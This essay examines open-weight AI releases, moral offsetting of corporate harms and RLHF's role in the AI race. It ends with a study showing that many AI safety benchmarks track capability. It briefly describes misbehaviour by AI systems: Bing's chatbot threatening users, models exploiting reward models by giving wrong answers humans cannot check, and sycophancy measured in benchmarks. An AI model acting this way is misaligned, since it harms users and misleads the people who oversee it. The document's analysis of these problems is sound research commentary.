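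Bell's monopoly had paid for the research, but the public got more out of it after Bell lost the power to decide who could use it. This is evidence against the idea that a company must keep control of its discoveries for them to do much good. But the settlement covered patents that Bell already held, so it does not show whether Bell Labs would have made the same discoveries without monopoly profits. Later events give some reason to doubt that it would have. The government broke up the Bell System in 1984, and in 2008 the company that then owned Bell Labs withdrew from basic physics research, though the collapse of the telecommunications industry in the early 2000s had also hurt that company badly.

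The licences for React and PyTorch already let outsiders do roughly what the settlement let them do with Bell's patents, so the comparison is more relevant to what technology companies keep to themselves, such as the weights of their best AI models.

### What a company gains by giving software away

Giving away software can be good business, partly because it makes other products cheaper. Economists call two goods complements if people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other. Meta sells advertising and needs AI to choose what its users see. If it gives away a good AI model, companies that sell access to similar models have to lower their prices or improve what they offer. AI then becomes cheaper for Meta and for the people who make the videos and advertisements in its apps. This reduces the income of companies that depend on selling access to models,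 but it doesn't harm Meta's advertising business.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made many of these arguments himself in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes the passage in which he wrote that selling access to models "isn't our business model" and that Meta must avoid being locked into a competitor's closed system. He also argued that releasing one model gives away little, because competitors will soon have something as good.

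Outsiders can also help maintain what a company releases. Fortune (2023) reported that when Meta released its Llama 2 model, the company said developers would find and fix problems and its own teams would learn from them. Outside help probably saves more work on ordinary software, since volunteers can correct code more easily than a model's weights.

A free product can also become a standard that others have to follow. Meta publishes the designs of its servers and data centres, and Zuckerberg wrote in the same letter that this had saved the company billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on them. Chip makers likewise adapt their processors to PyTorch because so many customers use it, which gives Meta more suppliers to choose from. Hiring is also easier because new engineers already know Meta's tools.

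None of this makes the software less useful. But other companies have the same reasons to give software away, which weakens the claim that only one unusually generous company would have provided it. Google, for example, released TensorFlow before Meta released PyTorch.

### The case that openness helps the largest companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024) that openness can strengthen the companies it is supposed to challenge. They note that building large AI systems takes enormous computing power, data and labour, which few companies have, and that publishing a model's weights shares none of these. People who build on a company's free tools help make them the standard, and the company can use the best of their work in its own products. Companies can also point to openness when asking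 governments for lighter regulation. Widder, Whittaker and West conclude that openness will not spread power over AI more widely unless governments also act on the concentration of resources.

The first part of the argument is stronger for building models than for using them. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of an AI model that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This gives a small company real independence, since Meta cannot cut off its access or raise the price of a copy it already has. But the small company could not have trained the model. Meta trained the more capable Muse Wonder series, released three days earlier, in a data centre that draws power on the scale of a gigawatt.

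One reply is that software released for selfish reasons can still help the people who use it. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model and almost never agrees with Zuckerberg, yet it backs him on open-source AI because it fears that a few very rich people will control everything. A student who learns to build AI models with PyTorch gains the same skills whatever Meta's motives were.

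This reply succeeds against the claim that bad motives make the software worthless. It doesn't address the worry about power, which concerns companies and toolkits that never got started because a free product from Meta or Google left no room for them. An estimate of what would have existed anyway should include these losses. They are hard to see, so people will tend to leave them out and give the large companies too much credit.

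### Whether Meta's newest models are open

Meta now releases some of its models openly and keeps its best ones closed. Its policy has changed direction twice since Zuckerberg's 2024 letter.

| Model | Date | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Llama series | From February 2023 | Weights, under Meta's own licences |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No weights at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights of a small model, under a standard permissive licence |
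| Muse Wonder series | October 12, 2026 | Access through Meta's own services |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15, 2026 | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

Meta called the Muse Wonder models its most capable in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Three days later it described Muse Spark Open as the most capable American model with open weights, which implies that the Muse Wonder weights are not public. Muse Spark Open is not strictly open source. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use it for free, though presumably not all. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, objected to restrictions on Llama 2 in 2023, as Entrepreneur reported. Muse Glimmer comes closest to being open source because its licence lets anyone use, change and sell it, but users still don't get everything that went into making it.

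Business incentives explain part of the change. The 2024 letter relied on Meta not selling access to models, which it now does. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that critics were already saying Meta favoured openness because it had come late to AI. A company that is behind loses little by giving its model away and can hurt the leaders. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that the return to open weights in August may have been an attempt to regain momentum after disappointing models, and that it gives Meta a political argument for government support. Muse Wonder, which Meta has kept closed, is much closer to the leaders. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that its fuller version came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a composite index of AI benchmarks.

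Safety may be another reason to keep the model closed. According to Riley, Meta does not rule out that the fuller version of Muse Wonder would reach the company's threshold for high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Some of those safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who downloaded the weights could leave them out. Keeping such a model closed may be both responsible and profitable, so it is hard to tell from outside which reason decided the matter. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If the board publishes its reasons, outsiders will find it easier to judge.

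The speed of the changes suggests that a company shares its work only as long as it has a reason to. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) points out that Meta promised to release weights for Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model. Google DeepMind also changed course. In 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 without the code, and its free website limited how many predictions scientists could make and barred commercial use. After protests, it released the code six months later but limited the weights to academic use. By then its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to look for drugs.

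Past releases are fairly secure because a company cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. How much that protects users depends on what the company released. Programmers could keep improving PyTorch without Meta, at some expense. People who rely on Llama can keep the last weights Meta published and adapt them to new tasks, but few could afford to train a successor.

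## Whether good work can offset harm

Suppose a company deserves full credit for its contributions, but its core product does serious harm that the product's own benefits do not justify. Whether the contributions make up for the harm is a moral question. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with carbon emissions, because many people already pay to offset theirs. For example, a passenger can fly to Thailand and pay a charity to plant enough trees to absorb the flight's carbon dioxide. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), by Dan Baras, points out that if offsetting works, an average American can go on emitting more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt for only about $210. Baras rejects the idea that emitting and then paying is morally the same as never emitting.

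Offsetting means doing a separate good act to make an otherwise wrong, harmful act permissible. If planting trees can offset taking a flight, perhaps releasing free software can offset running Instagram.

### The argument for offsetting

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, set out the case in *Can we offset immorality?* (2016). One of her examples is a person who thinks it wrong to eat steak, because buying it leads farmers to raise more cattle that will have bad lives. The steak causes 10 units of expected harm. The person eats it but also gives $50, which would otherwise have gone on new shoes, to an effective animal charity, and the gift does 50 units of good. In general form, the argument is this:

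1. It is permissible to do neither the harmful act nor the good one.
2. Doing both leaves the world at least as good as doing neither.
3. Anything at least as good as a permissible option is also permissible.
4. Therefore it is permissible to do both.

Nobody was obliged to start a social network or write React. So if a world with Instagram, React and PyTorch is at least as good as a world with none of them, Meta does nothing wrong by supplying all three. These worlds are hard to compare in practice, but the argument's main moral assumption is its third premise, that a choice is permissible if its outcome is at least as good as that of a permissible alternative. This sounds like common sense, since it is odd to blame people for doing better than they had to.

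The standard objection to offsetting is that a better option was available. A diner who eats a steak and gives $50 could have skipped the steak and still given the money, and Meta could release React while making Instagram less harmful. The argument for offsetting leaves out this option because it compares doing both acts with doing neither.

Askell first replied that the objection demands too much, because if only the best option is permissible, a vegetarian who gives nothing to charity also acts wrongly. Askell's second reply was that the diner would not have given the money without the steak. Philosophers called actualists judge an act by what would really happen otherwise, including what the same person would later choose. Suppose you have papers to grade tonight and know that if you go to the cinema, you will fall asleep without grading them. You could do both, but you won't, so an actualist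 concludes that you should stay at home.

The actualist reply lets people use their own unwillingness as an excuse. Askell later co-wrote a more sceptical paper, *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, with John and Wilkinson. They point out that actualism can justify an offset only if the person is nearly certain not to do the good act otherwise and cannot simply do it now. Meta's managers could decide today to keep paying for work on PyTorch whatever they do about Instagram. If they would refuse, they would need to defend that choice separately.

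A case from the philosopher Joe Horton, discussed in Theron Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), answers the worry about demandingness too. Two children are about to die. You can save one or both, and either way you will lose your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. Saving one child is better than doing nothing, yet it seems wrong, because you could have saved the other without losing anything more. If so, an act can be better than a permissible option and still be wrong, and the third premise is false. This doesn't require anyone to do as much good as possible, since you may still keep your arms, but you do need a good reason for passing over the better option. A company's reason will usually be that the better option would reduce its profit, and someone then has to argue that the profit is worth the harm.

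Askell's larger worry was that the argument might justify any harm if the offset were large enough. John and colleagues imagine Marvin, who enjoys arson. He burns down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to fire safety in poor countries to prevent at least as many deaths. Hardly anyone thinks the donation makes the arson permissible. Askell had suggested in 2016 that a society that accepted such offsetting would be terrible to live in, and that people who make a habit of it tend to do more harm overall, which is partly a question for psychologists. She concluded that offsetting is permissible for trivial wrongs at most. But it troubled her that her reasons depended on how the world happens to be, since they leave open that acts like Marvin's would be permissible in some other circumstances.

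### Four kinds of offset

John and colleagues distinguish offsets by whom they help and how. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot and then acts to offset what he did.

| Kind of offset | What Hiroki does | A company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the harm | Catches the brick before it lands | A safety fix to the same product |
| Compensating the victim | Pays Gemma's hospital bills after the brick breaks her foot | A settlement fund that pays injured users |
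| Sparing others a similar harm | Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Free tools that help other websites find images of child abuse |
| Doing unrelated good | Gives to Unicef | A software library such as React, or a scientific discovery such as AlphaFold |

John and colleagues think prevention is the only kind of offsetting that can make the original act permissible on most moral theories, because it leaves no harm for anyone to complain about. The prevention must be complete and come before the harm occurs. The overnight block that Meta accepted in August 2026 may protect a teenager's sleep next year, but it does nothing about sleep lost in 2019. Safety research at an AI lab often aims to prevent harm from the lab's own product, so it has a better claim to count as an offset than React does.

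Compensation is owed, but it doesn't erase the wrong. Hiroki still should not have dropped the brick, and he would wrong Gemma again if he refused to pay her bills. Paying them also doesn't offset any other harm he does. Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, considers the rule that a good act can offset a bad one only if it goes beyond what the person already owed. Under this rule, Jeff can't offset eating meat by not murdering people, even though refraining from murder matters far more. Likewise, if Kaley's verdict survives appeal, Meta and YouTube will owe her the money, so paying her will not offset harm to other users. Meta's settlement with the states is harder to place in the table, because the money counts as compensation only to the extent that the states spend it on the people Instagram hurt.

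Many people feel that a good deed makes up for a harm better if it is similar to the harm. John and colleagues doubt that similarity matters much in itself. They think it matters mainly as a signal, since someone who has caused a kind of harm ought to show others that it is bad. Askell had made a related point with her steak example. If $30 for a human charity did as much good as $50 for an animal charity, a person who cared only about total welfare would have no reason to prefer the animal charity.

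The main problem with citing React in Instagram's defence is that React's benefits go to people other than any children Instagram harms, not that software has nothing to do with children. If Meta funded an excellent programme for anxious teenagers in Brazil, it would not help an anxious teenager in New Mexico.

Foerster, like John and colleagues, calls a good act an offset only if the person does it to make up for the harm. Meta had business reasons for releasing React and PyTorch, so by this definition the releases were probably never offsets, just good acts that defenders cite afterwards. John and colleagues think good acts done for other reasons are even less likely than offsets to excuse a harm.

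Foerster argues that a good act may reduce how much blame a person deserves overall, even if it cannot make the bad act permissible. How much depends on the motive. Someone who donates purely to clear their record deserves little praise, but if they also care about the people they help, they deserve more, and a large enough good deed could outweigh the blame. Giving a kidney to a stranger deserves so much praise that even 5% of it might outweigh the blame for eating meat. An executive who gives away a fortune could therefore be a fairly good person overall and still have run a company that did wrong.

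### The impossibility result

John and colleagues also offer an argument that does not depend on any one moral theory. It concerns offsets that spare strangers a similar harm but do nothing for the victims. They list five claims that each seem hard to deny, and prove that the five cannot all be true:

- Some offsets work. At least one wrong act becomes permissible if the person also spares others a similar harm.
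- Some wrongs are too grave. For at least one wrong act, such as Marvin's arson, no good act would be enough.
- There is no arbitrary cut-off. If a good act can offset one wrong, then some good act, perhaps a larger one, can offset a wrong that is only negligibly worse.
- Seriousness is transitive. If one wrong is no less serious than a second, and the second is no less serious than a third, then the first is no less serious than the third.
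- There are no gaps. Between any two wrong acts that differ noticeably in seriousness, there is a possible act that falls in between.

The proof starts from a small wrong that some good act can offset, such as a minor case of pollution. Because seriousness is transitive and has no gaps, we can line up a series of possible acts, b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ, that begins with the pollution and ends with the arson, each only very slightly worse than the one before. Some good act can offset b₁, and because there is no arbitrary cut-off, the same is true of b₂, then b₃, and so on up to bₙ. But bₙ is the arson, which nothing can offset, so at least one of the five claims is false.

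One reply is that there is a gap in how bad wrongs are, for example because killing is far worse than any lesser wrong. John and colleagues respond by describing a series of acts, each slightly more likely to kill someone than the last, that starts with one certain to cause only a paper cut and ends with certain murder. It would be strange if one tiny increase in the chance of death made an act far worse.

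They conclude that we should give up the claim that some offsets work. They say it appealed to us because we confuse having a duty to offset with having done nothing wrong. A passenger who has flown ought to pay for the trees, but that doesn't show the flight was permissible. Similarly, someone who punches a colleague should perhaps give money to an anti-bullying charity as well as apologise, but the punch was still wrong.

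The claim that there is no cut-off is probably the easiest of the five to resist. To show that a cut-off would be odd, John and colleagues imagine that $10,000 for workplace safety offsets breaking a colleague's arm, while millions would not offset a very slightly worse break. But the price could climb without limit as wrongs get worse. If seriousness, *s*, runs from 0 to 100 and the price in millions of dollars is *s*/(100 − *s*), an act at 50 costs $1 million to offset, one at 99 costs $99 million and one at 99.9 costs $999 million. At 100 no sum is enough. Someone would still have to explain why the cut-off falls where it does, but the price would no longer jump from a modest sum to infinity.

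This reply could help someone defending small offsets, but it would help a company accused of grave harm much less, because offsetting that harm would take an enormous amount of good or the harm would lie beyond the cut-off.

### Which moral theories leave room for offsetting

Foerster worked through the main moral theories and found that a few can allow offsetting. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Those who require the best possible result can allow offsetting if they are actualists, for the reason Askell gave, but not if they count everything the person could have done. Other consequentialists require only that people do enough good. They can let a large gift make up for a harm if they add up the good and harm done over a whole life, but not if they assess each act separately.

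John and colleagues object to using a single fixed threshold for how much good is enough, because in a very happy world someone could burn down a house and the total good would still exceed the threshold. Similarly, a wealthy company that has already done a great deal of good could cause serious harm and still meet it.

Another approach is to ask which general rules would do the most good. Rules that forbid the harm and require the good deed regardless would be best if everybody kept them. But people often fall short of demanding rules, so a more lenient code that allowed offsetting might achieve more in practice. Foerster thinks this leaves the question open. Followers of Kant have less room to allow offsetting, because they hold that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and kindness to someone else does not change how we treated the victim. They do allow some discretion about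 whom to help, so someone who has helped Gail may not have to help Ben, but this discretion does not extend to harming people.

A more generous view appears in the programme of the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022). On this view, nobody has to spend a whole life helping strangers or removing every small harm they cause. Past or future efforts to help others can therefore make some harm permissible, even if those efforts are unrelated to the harm. For example, giving more to charity might entitle someone to more Sunday drives. But such efforts may not excuse breaching a duty owed to a particular person. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar distinction in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), a reply to Askell. He separates the question of how good the world is from moral rules and from law, and suggests that we can offset making the world a little worse but not breaking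 the rules.

These views would excuse part of what critics hold against Meta, but probably not the worst. If Instagram merely makes millions of adults waste a little time, Meta's software might make up for that. But negligence means failing in a duty of care to someone, and a jury found that Meta's negligence helped to harm Kaley. New Mexico's juries also found many breaches of consumer law. Unless Meta wins on appeal, these findings stand, and even these generous views tend not to let good work offset such wrongs.

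### Reducing the same harm

Some philosophers accept offsetting when it reduces the very harm that the person has increased. *Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) describes a villain's machine that is about to give an innocent person an electric shock, which will hurt more the more weight is on a scale. A bystander puts a one-pound weight on the scale and takes a different one-pound weight off. This seems permissible, even though the new weight still does harm by making the shock worse than it would be without it. Deigan concludes that the usual rule against doing harm is slightly wrong, and that the rule should be that a person's total contribution to any particular harm must not be positive.

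Deigan's rule defines the same harm narrowly. If the bystander stops the villain and then gives the victim an equally painful shock, the victim is no worse off overall, but the bystander has done wrong because that shock is a new harm and entirely the bystander's doing. The bystander also may not make the shock longer but weaker without the victim's consent.

A technology company could sometimes meet this standard. Suppose other apps are going to keep a teenager up two hours past bedtime. Meta's app would add half an hour, but Meta also supplies a tool that removes half an hour that same night. The teenager then loses no more sleep than they would have without Meta. React and AlphaFold cannot offset harm in this way.

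Barry and Cullity apply a related test to risk in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* They describe a town where motor boats release toxins into the river, endangering people downstream. Meg goes boating but runs a machine that extracts as much toxin from the river as her boat adds, so nobody downstream faces a higher risk than if she had stayed at home. Greg pollutes the same river but runs his extractor in a different one. The total amount of toxin is the same in both cases, but Greg has endangered one group of people and protected another. It is unclear how he could justify this to the first group. A company that harms teenagers and helps software developers is in much the same position.

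Barry and Cullity disagree with John and colleagues about whether carbon offsets resemble Meg's case or Greg's. Weather is chaotic, so adding carbon dioxide over the Atlantic and removing it in the Congo leads to different storms decades later, which will kill some people who would have lived and spare others. John and colleagues conclude that the offset doesn't prevent the harm. Barry and Cullity answer that no one can know who these people will be, so nobody's risk has gone up. They compare offsetting to shaking the bag before a lottery that decides who will suffer some harm. Shaking it probably changes who loses, but doesn't make anyone more likely to lose. Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, and Byrne, in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, also defend carbon offsets.

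John and colleagues reply with the example of a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd, then throws the crowd a bulletproof vest, which lowers everyone's risk by as much as the shots raised it. She still seems to act wrongly. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that only risk matters, though her wish to kill civilians for money may explain some of our reaction. The dispute matters less for companies such as Meta, because we can usually tell in advance which group a product endangers and which group the free software helps.

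Delay can also mean that a company helps different people from those it harmed. For example, it might harm today's users and publish research that protects users ten years from now. Barry and Cullity accept that carbon offsets have this problem but think it is small. They start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Most of that harm is spread over a thousand years, so if the offsets lag by one year, the remaining loss is about a thousandth of six months, or four hours. A social media company that harms children could not make the same argument, because a childhood lasts only a few years and a one-year delay is a much larger share of it.

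In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson asks why anyone should buy carbon offsets that don't help the people harmed by their own emissions. Offsetting a lifetime's emissions adds at most seven years in total to other people's lives, while the same money given to a malaria charity would be expected to save at least one child. Similar reasoning applies to defending Meta by pointing to React. If good unrelated to the harm counts, software is a strange choice unless it does more good than anything else Meta could fund.

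Barry and Cullity's answer is the most useful for judging companies. They argue that if you can do something without a serious risk to others, you cannot justify doing it the risky way by spending the money you save on doing more good elsewhere. So if a change to Instagram would remove a serious risk to children at a reasonable cost, Meta cannot justify leaving the risk in place by pointing to what it spent on PyTorch.

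### Paying someone else to stop

A company might prevent someone else from creating a risk instead of removing an existing one. Barry and Cullity call this forestalling and generally reject it as a way to offset harm. A social media company would be forestalling if it paid a smaller rival to drop endless scrolling but kept the feature in its own app.

In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey thinks this is too strict. Suppose the river contains 1,000 units of toxin, and every 100 units are expected to cause one death. You want to go boating, which will add 100 units, and your neighbour Ned plans to add another 100. You have $100 to spend. An extractor removes one unit per dollar, and Ned will stay at home if you pay him $50.

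| How you spend the money | Toxin left in the river |
|---|---|
| $100 on extraction | 1,100 units |
| $50 to Ned and nothing else | 1,100 units |
| $50 to Ned and $50 on extraction | 1,050 units |

People downstream are safest if you divide the money. But Barry and Cullity's rule permits spending it all on extraction and forbids dividing it, because paying Ned earns you no credit. Berkey proposes that you must spend at least as much as it would cost to remove your own risk, on whatever combination of measures reduces the danger most. If you cannot remove your risk, you may not go boating at all, since you would only be taking Ned's place. Berkey's rule seems better because it protects the people downstream without letting anyone benefit from a neighbour's bad intentions. It also stops a company from buying a cheap concession from a rival instead of paying to fix its own product.

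Richard Yetter Chappell is more sympathetic to forestalling. In *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (2020), he considers a polluter who pays a neighbour not to dump a barrel of waste in a river, then dumps her own, which ruins a farm. Chappell blames the neighbour, because the farm would have been ruined even without the polluter, whereas she would have disposed of her barrel safely if the neighbour had not been there. One reader replied with the case of a rescuer who pulls a swimmer out of the sea just before a shark reaches him, then accepts $10 to throw him back. The swimmer dies as he would have without the rescuer, but the rescuer is plainly to blame. Chappell agreed that if lives were at stake, the polluter might have to both pay the neighbour and keep her own barrel out of the river.

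The shark case shows the problem with judging an act only against what would have happened without the person. Once I have you in the boat, I can leave you there, so what I do must be judged against that option. A company likewise has more options than continuing as it is or never having existed.

### When only the harmful product can pay for the good

The standard objection to offsetting, that the good act was available without the harmful one, does not always apply. John and colleagues mention someone who can afford an offset only because of money earned on the business trip that caused the emissions. They think such cases are uncommon and doubt that they are offsets at all, since the person is choosing the lesser evil. Foerster also excludes cases where the good act requires the bad one, such as stepping on a bystander's foot when that is the only way to reach five people who need rescue.

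Technology companies, unlike most airline passengers, normally fund their good work through the business that causes the harm. Advertising pays for Google DeepMind's science and for most of Meta's work on PyTorch. People who cite this funding to argue that the contributions would not exist without the business are making a lesser-evil argument, which is the claim that a harmful course is justified because every available alternative is worse. The usual illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. AI labs make a version of this argument in which the worse alternative is to leave the technology to less careful rivals.

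A lesser-evil argument has to pass two tests. The good must be large enough compared with the harm (proportionality), and there must be no less harmful way to achieve it (necessity). *In Defence of Necessity* (Uniacke, 2023) argues that we should keep these tests separate. For example, diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five may be proportionate, but it is wrong if the trolley could be sent down an empty track.

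Suppose a company's core product does 100 units of harm beyond any good it does its users, and the profits fund contributions worth 150. Suppose it could instead sell a safer version that does 40 units of harm. It would earn less, but could still fund contributions worth 120.

| Option | Harm | Contributions | Contributions minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No business | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present business | 100 | 150 | 50 |
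| Reformed business | 40 | 120 | 80 |

Defenders usually compare the present business with no business at all, and by that comparison it comes out 50 units ahead. The reformed business does better still. By refusing to reform, the company adds 60 units of harm to gain 30 units of benefit, and it would need to justify that extra harm. The reformed business would be better than the present one as long as its harm was below 70 units.

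In the figures above, one unit of harm cancels one unit of benefit. But most people think it is worse to hurt someone than to fail to help someone else. If harm counts double, the present business scores 150 − 200 = −50, which is worse than no business at all, while the reformed one scores 120 − 80 = 40.

Both the benefit and the harm also need correcting for what would have happened anyway. In the earlier example of a software library, the company contributed only 36% of the library's value. At the same rate, the 150 units of benefit would shrink to 54, less than the harm. But Meta may be right that restricted teenagers will move to other apps. If half of the 60 units of harm that the reform removes reappeared elsewhere, total harm under the reformed business would be 70, and the two businesses would tie. Some critics would still prefer reform, since other companies would then be responsible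 for the displaced harm. A critic who cares only about outcomes would need to know how many teenagers move.

The comparison is useful only if the safer product is realistic. Meta's August settlement makes that product fairly concrete, because the company agreed to change the product and evidently expects to stay in business. Nobody yet knows how much harm the changes will prevent or how much income they will cost. But Meta can easily afford at least some of its contributions. Its pledge to the React Foundation, for example, is tiny next to what it will pay the states. If Instagram were safer, Meta could almost certainly still fund React, so funding React is very little reason to keep a harmful feature. Training a leading AI model costs far more, and a lab that studies its own models may have a better case that reform would cut into its research.

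If the company is not going to reform, we may still have to decide whether its present business is better than none. Pummer argues that someone who is not going to save both children may save one, even though it is wrong to save only one when they could save both. Similarly, an outsider could prefer Meta as it is to a world without Meta and still think Meta is wrong not to make Instagram safer.

Even if a company could justify its harm as the lesser evil, it would still have obligations. *Compensating beneficiaries* argues that people injured as a side effect of a military rescue may have a claim to compensation even if the rescue was justified and saved their lives. The teenagers whom Instagram has hurt have a stronger claim, since few of them have received a comparable benefit from Meta's good work, such as its React software library.

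## Safety research that also improves the product

Much of the safety research that could prevent harm from AI labs' models also makes those models better products. If the extra income and attention speed up the development of dangerous systems, the research may add to the risk it is meant to reduce. The dispute over whether it does began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots pleasant to use.

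### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it a great deal but doesn't make it helpful. If someone asks for a cake recipe, the model may continue with three more requests for recipes, because lists of questions are common online. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model further in three steps:

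1. People compare answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model learns their preferences. This "reward model" gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.
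3. The main model learns to score well. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which otherwise tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Alignment researchers were interested in training AI systems on human feedback because it is often easier to recognise good behaviour than to define it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without writing down what counts as a backflip.

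The same training made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out later that year. RLHF also makes offensive answers rarer, which protects a company's reputation, but Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) judge in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that companies benefit most from the models becoming more helpful.

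RLHF does not solve a harder part of alignment. The reward model learns what people approve of, so training may reward a wrong answer if they cannot tell it is wrong. This problem gets worse as models do work that people struggle to check. Researchers have proposed remedies, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods that benefit them sooner.

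### Whether RLHF sped up the race

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the years he had spent on RLHF at OpenAI. He argued that progress on harder alignment problems is difficult before anyone has put basic solutions into practice. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Once RLHF worked, they could study how it fails, and more ambitious proposals could use the same components.

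Christiano thought the research had done little to hasten dangerous AI, because cheaper substitutes, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and other companies would have developed RLHF anyway once chatbots became valuable. He also argued that if researchers hold back useful methods, people will underestimate AI for longer, and progress will be slower now but more abrupt later. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

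A commenter under the post disagreed, arguing that RLHF was almost the only real difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to the free chat window and to the public's surprise at how good language models had become, and he thought people would have found that out soon anyway.

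Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses are about the effect of releasing ChatGPT, and only part of that effect would be due to RLHF. Christiano thought the stronger criticism of safety-minded researchers was that they helped to train language models at all.

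Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, which the commenter took as a sign of what chatbots are like without RLHF. But it was only a guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and another participant thought the company had simply trained the chatbot badly.

The commenter also complained that people had defended RLHF research as work that nobody else would do, then excused it by saying somebody else would have done it. That would be inconsistent, but Christiano says he never doubted that others would develop RLHF. He thought doing it early was useful because researchers could start on the next problem sooner. If he is right, the research mostly made things happen earlier, and we should measure both its benefit and its harm by how much earlier they came.

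### Safety scores that rise with capabilities

Safetywashing means presenting work as progress in safety when it mainly advances capabilities or reputation. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, make this possible. If more capable models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a lab can report that its new model is safer without doing any safety work.

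Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

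Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. Benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure measures little besides general ability. They counted correlations below 40% as low.

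The table shows some of the results. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
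| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
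| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked models' capabilities. These benchmarks included both of the study's tests of whether people like a chatbot's answers, which is what RLHF is meant to improve. A lab could truthfully report that its new model is better at avoiding misconceptions without mentioning that it is also better at answering questions about weapons.

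Even two measures of the same property can differ in how closely they correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 50% confident and right half the time, while another is always 90% confident and right nine times out of ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, because the second is right more often. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20.1%.

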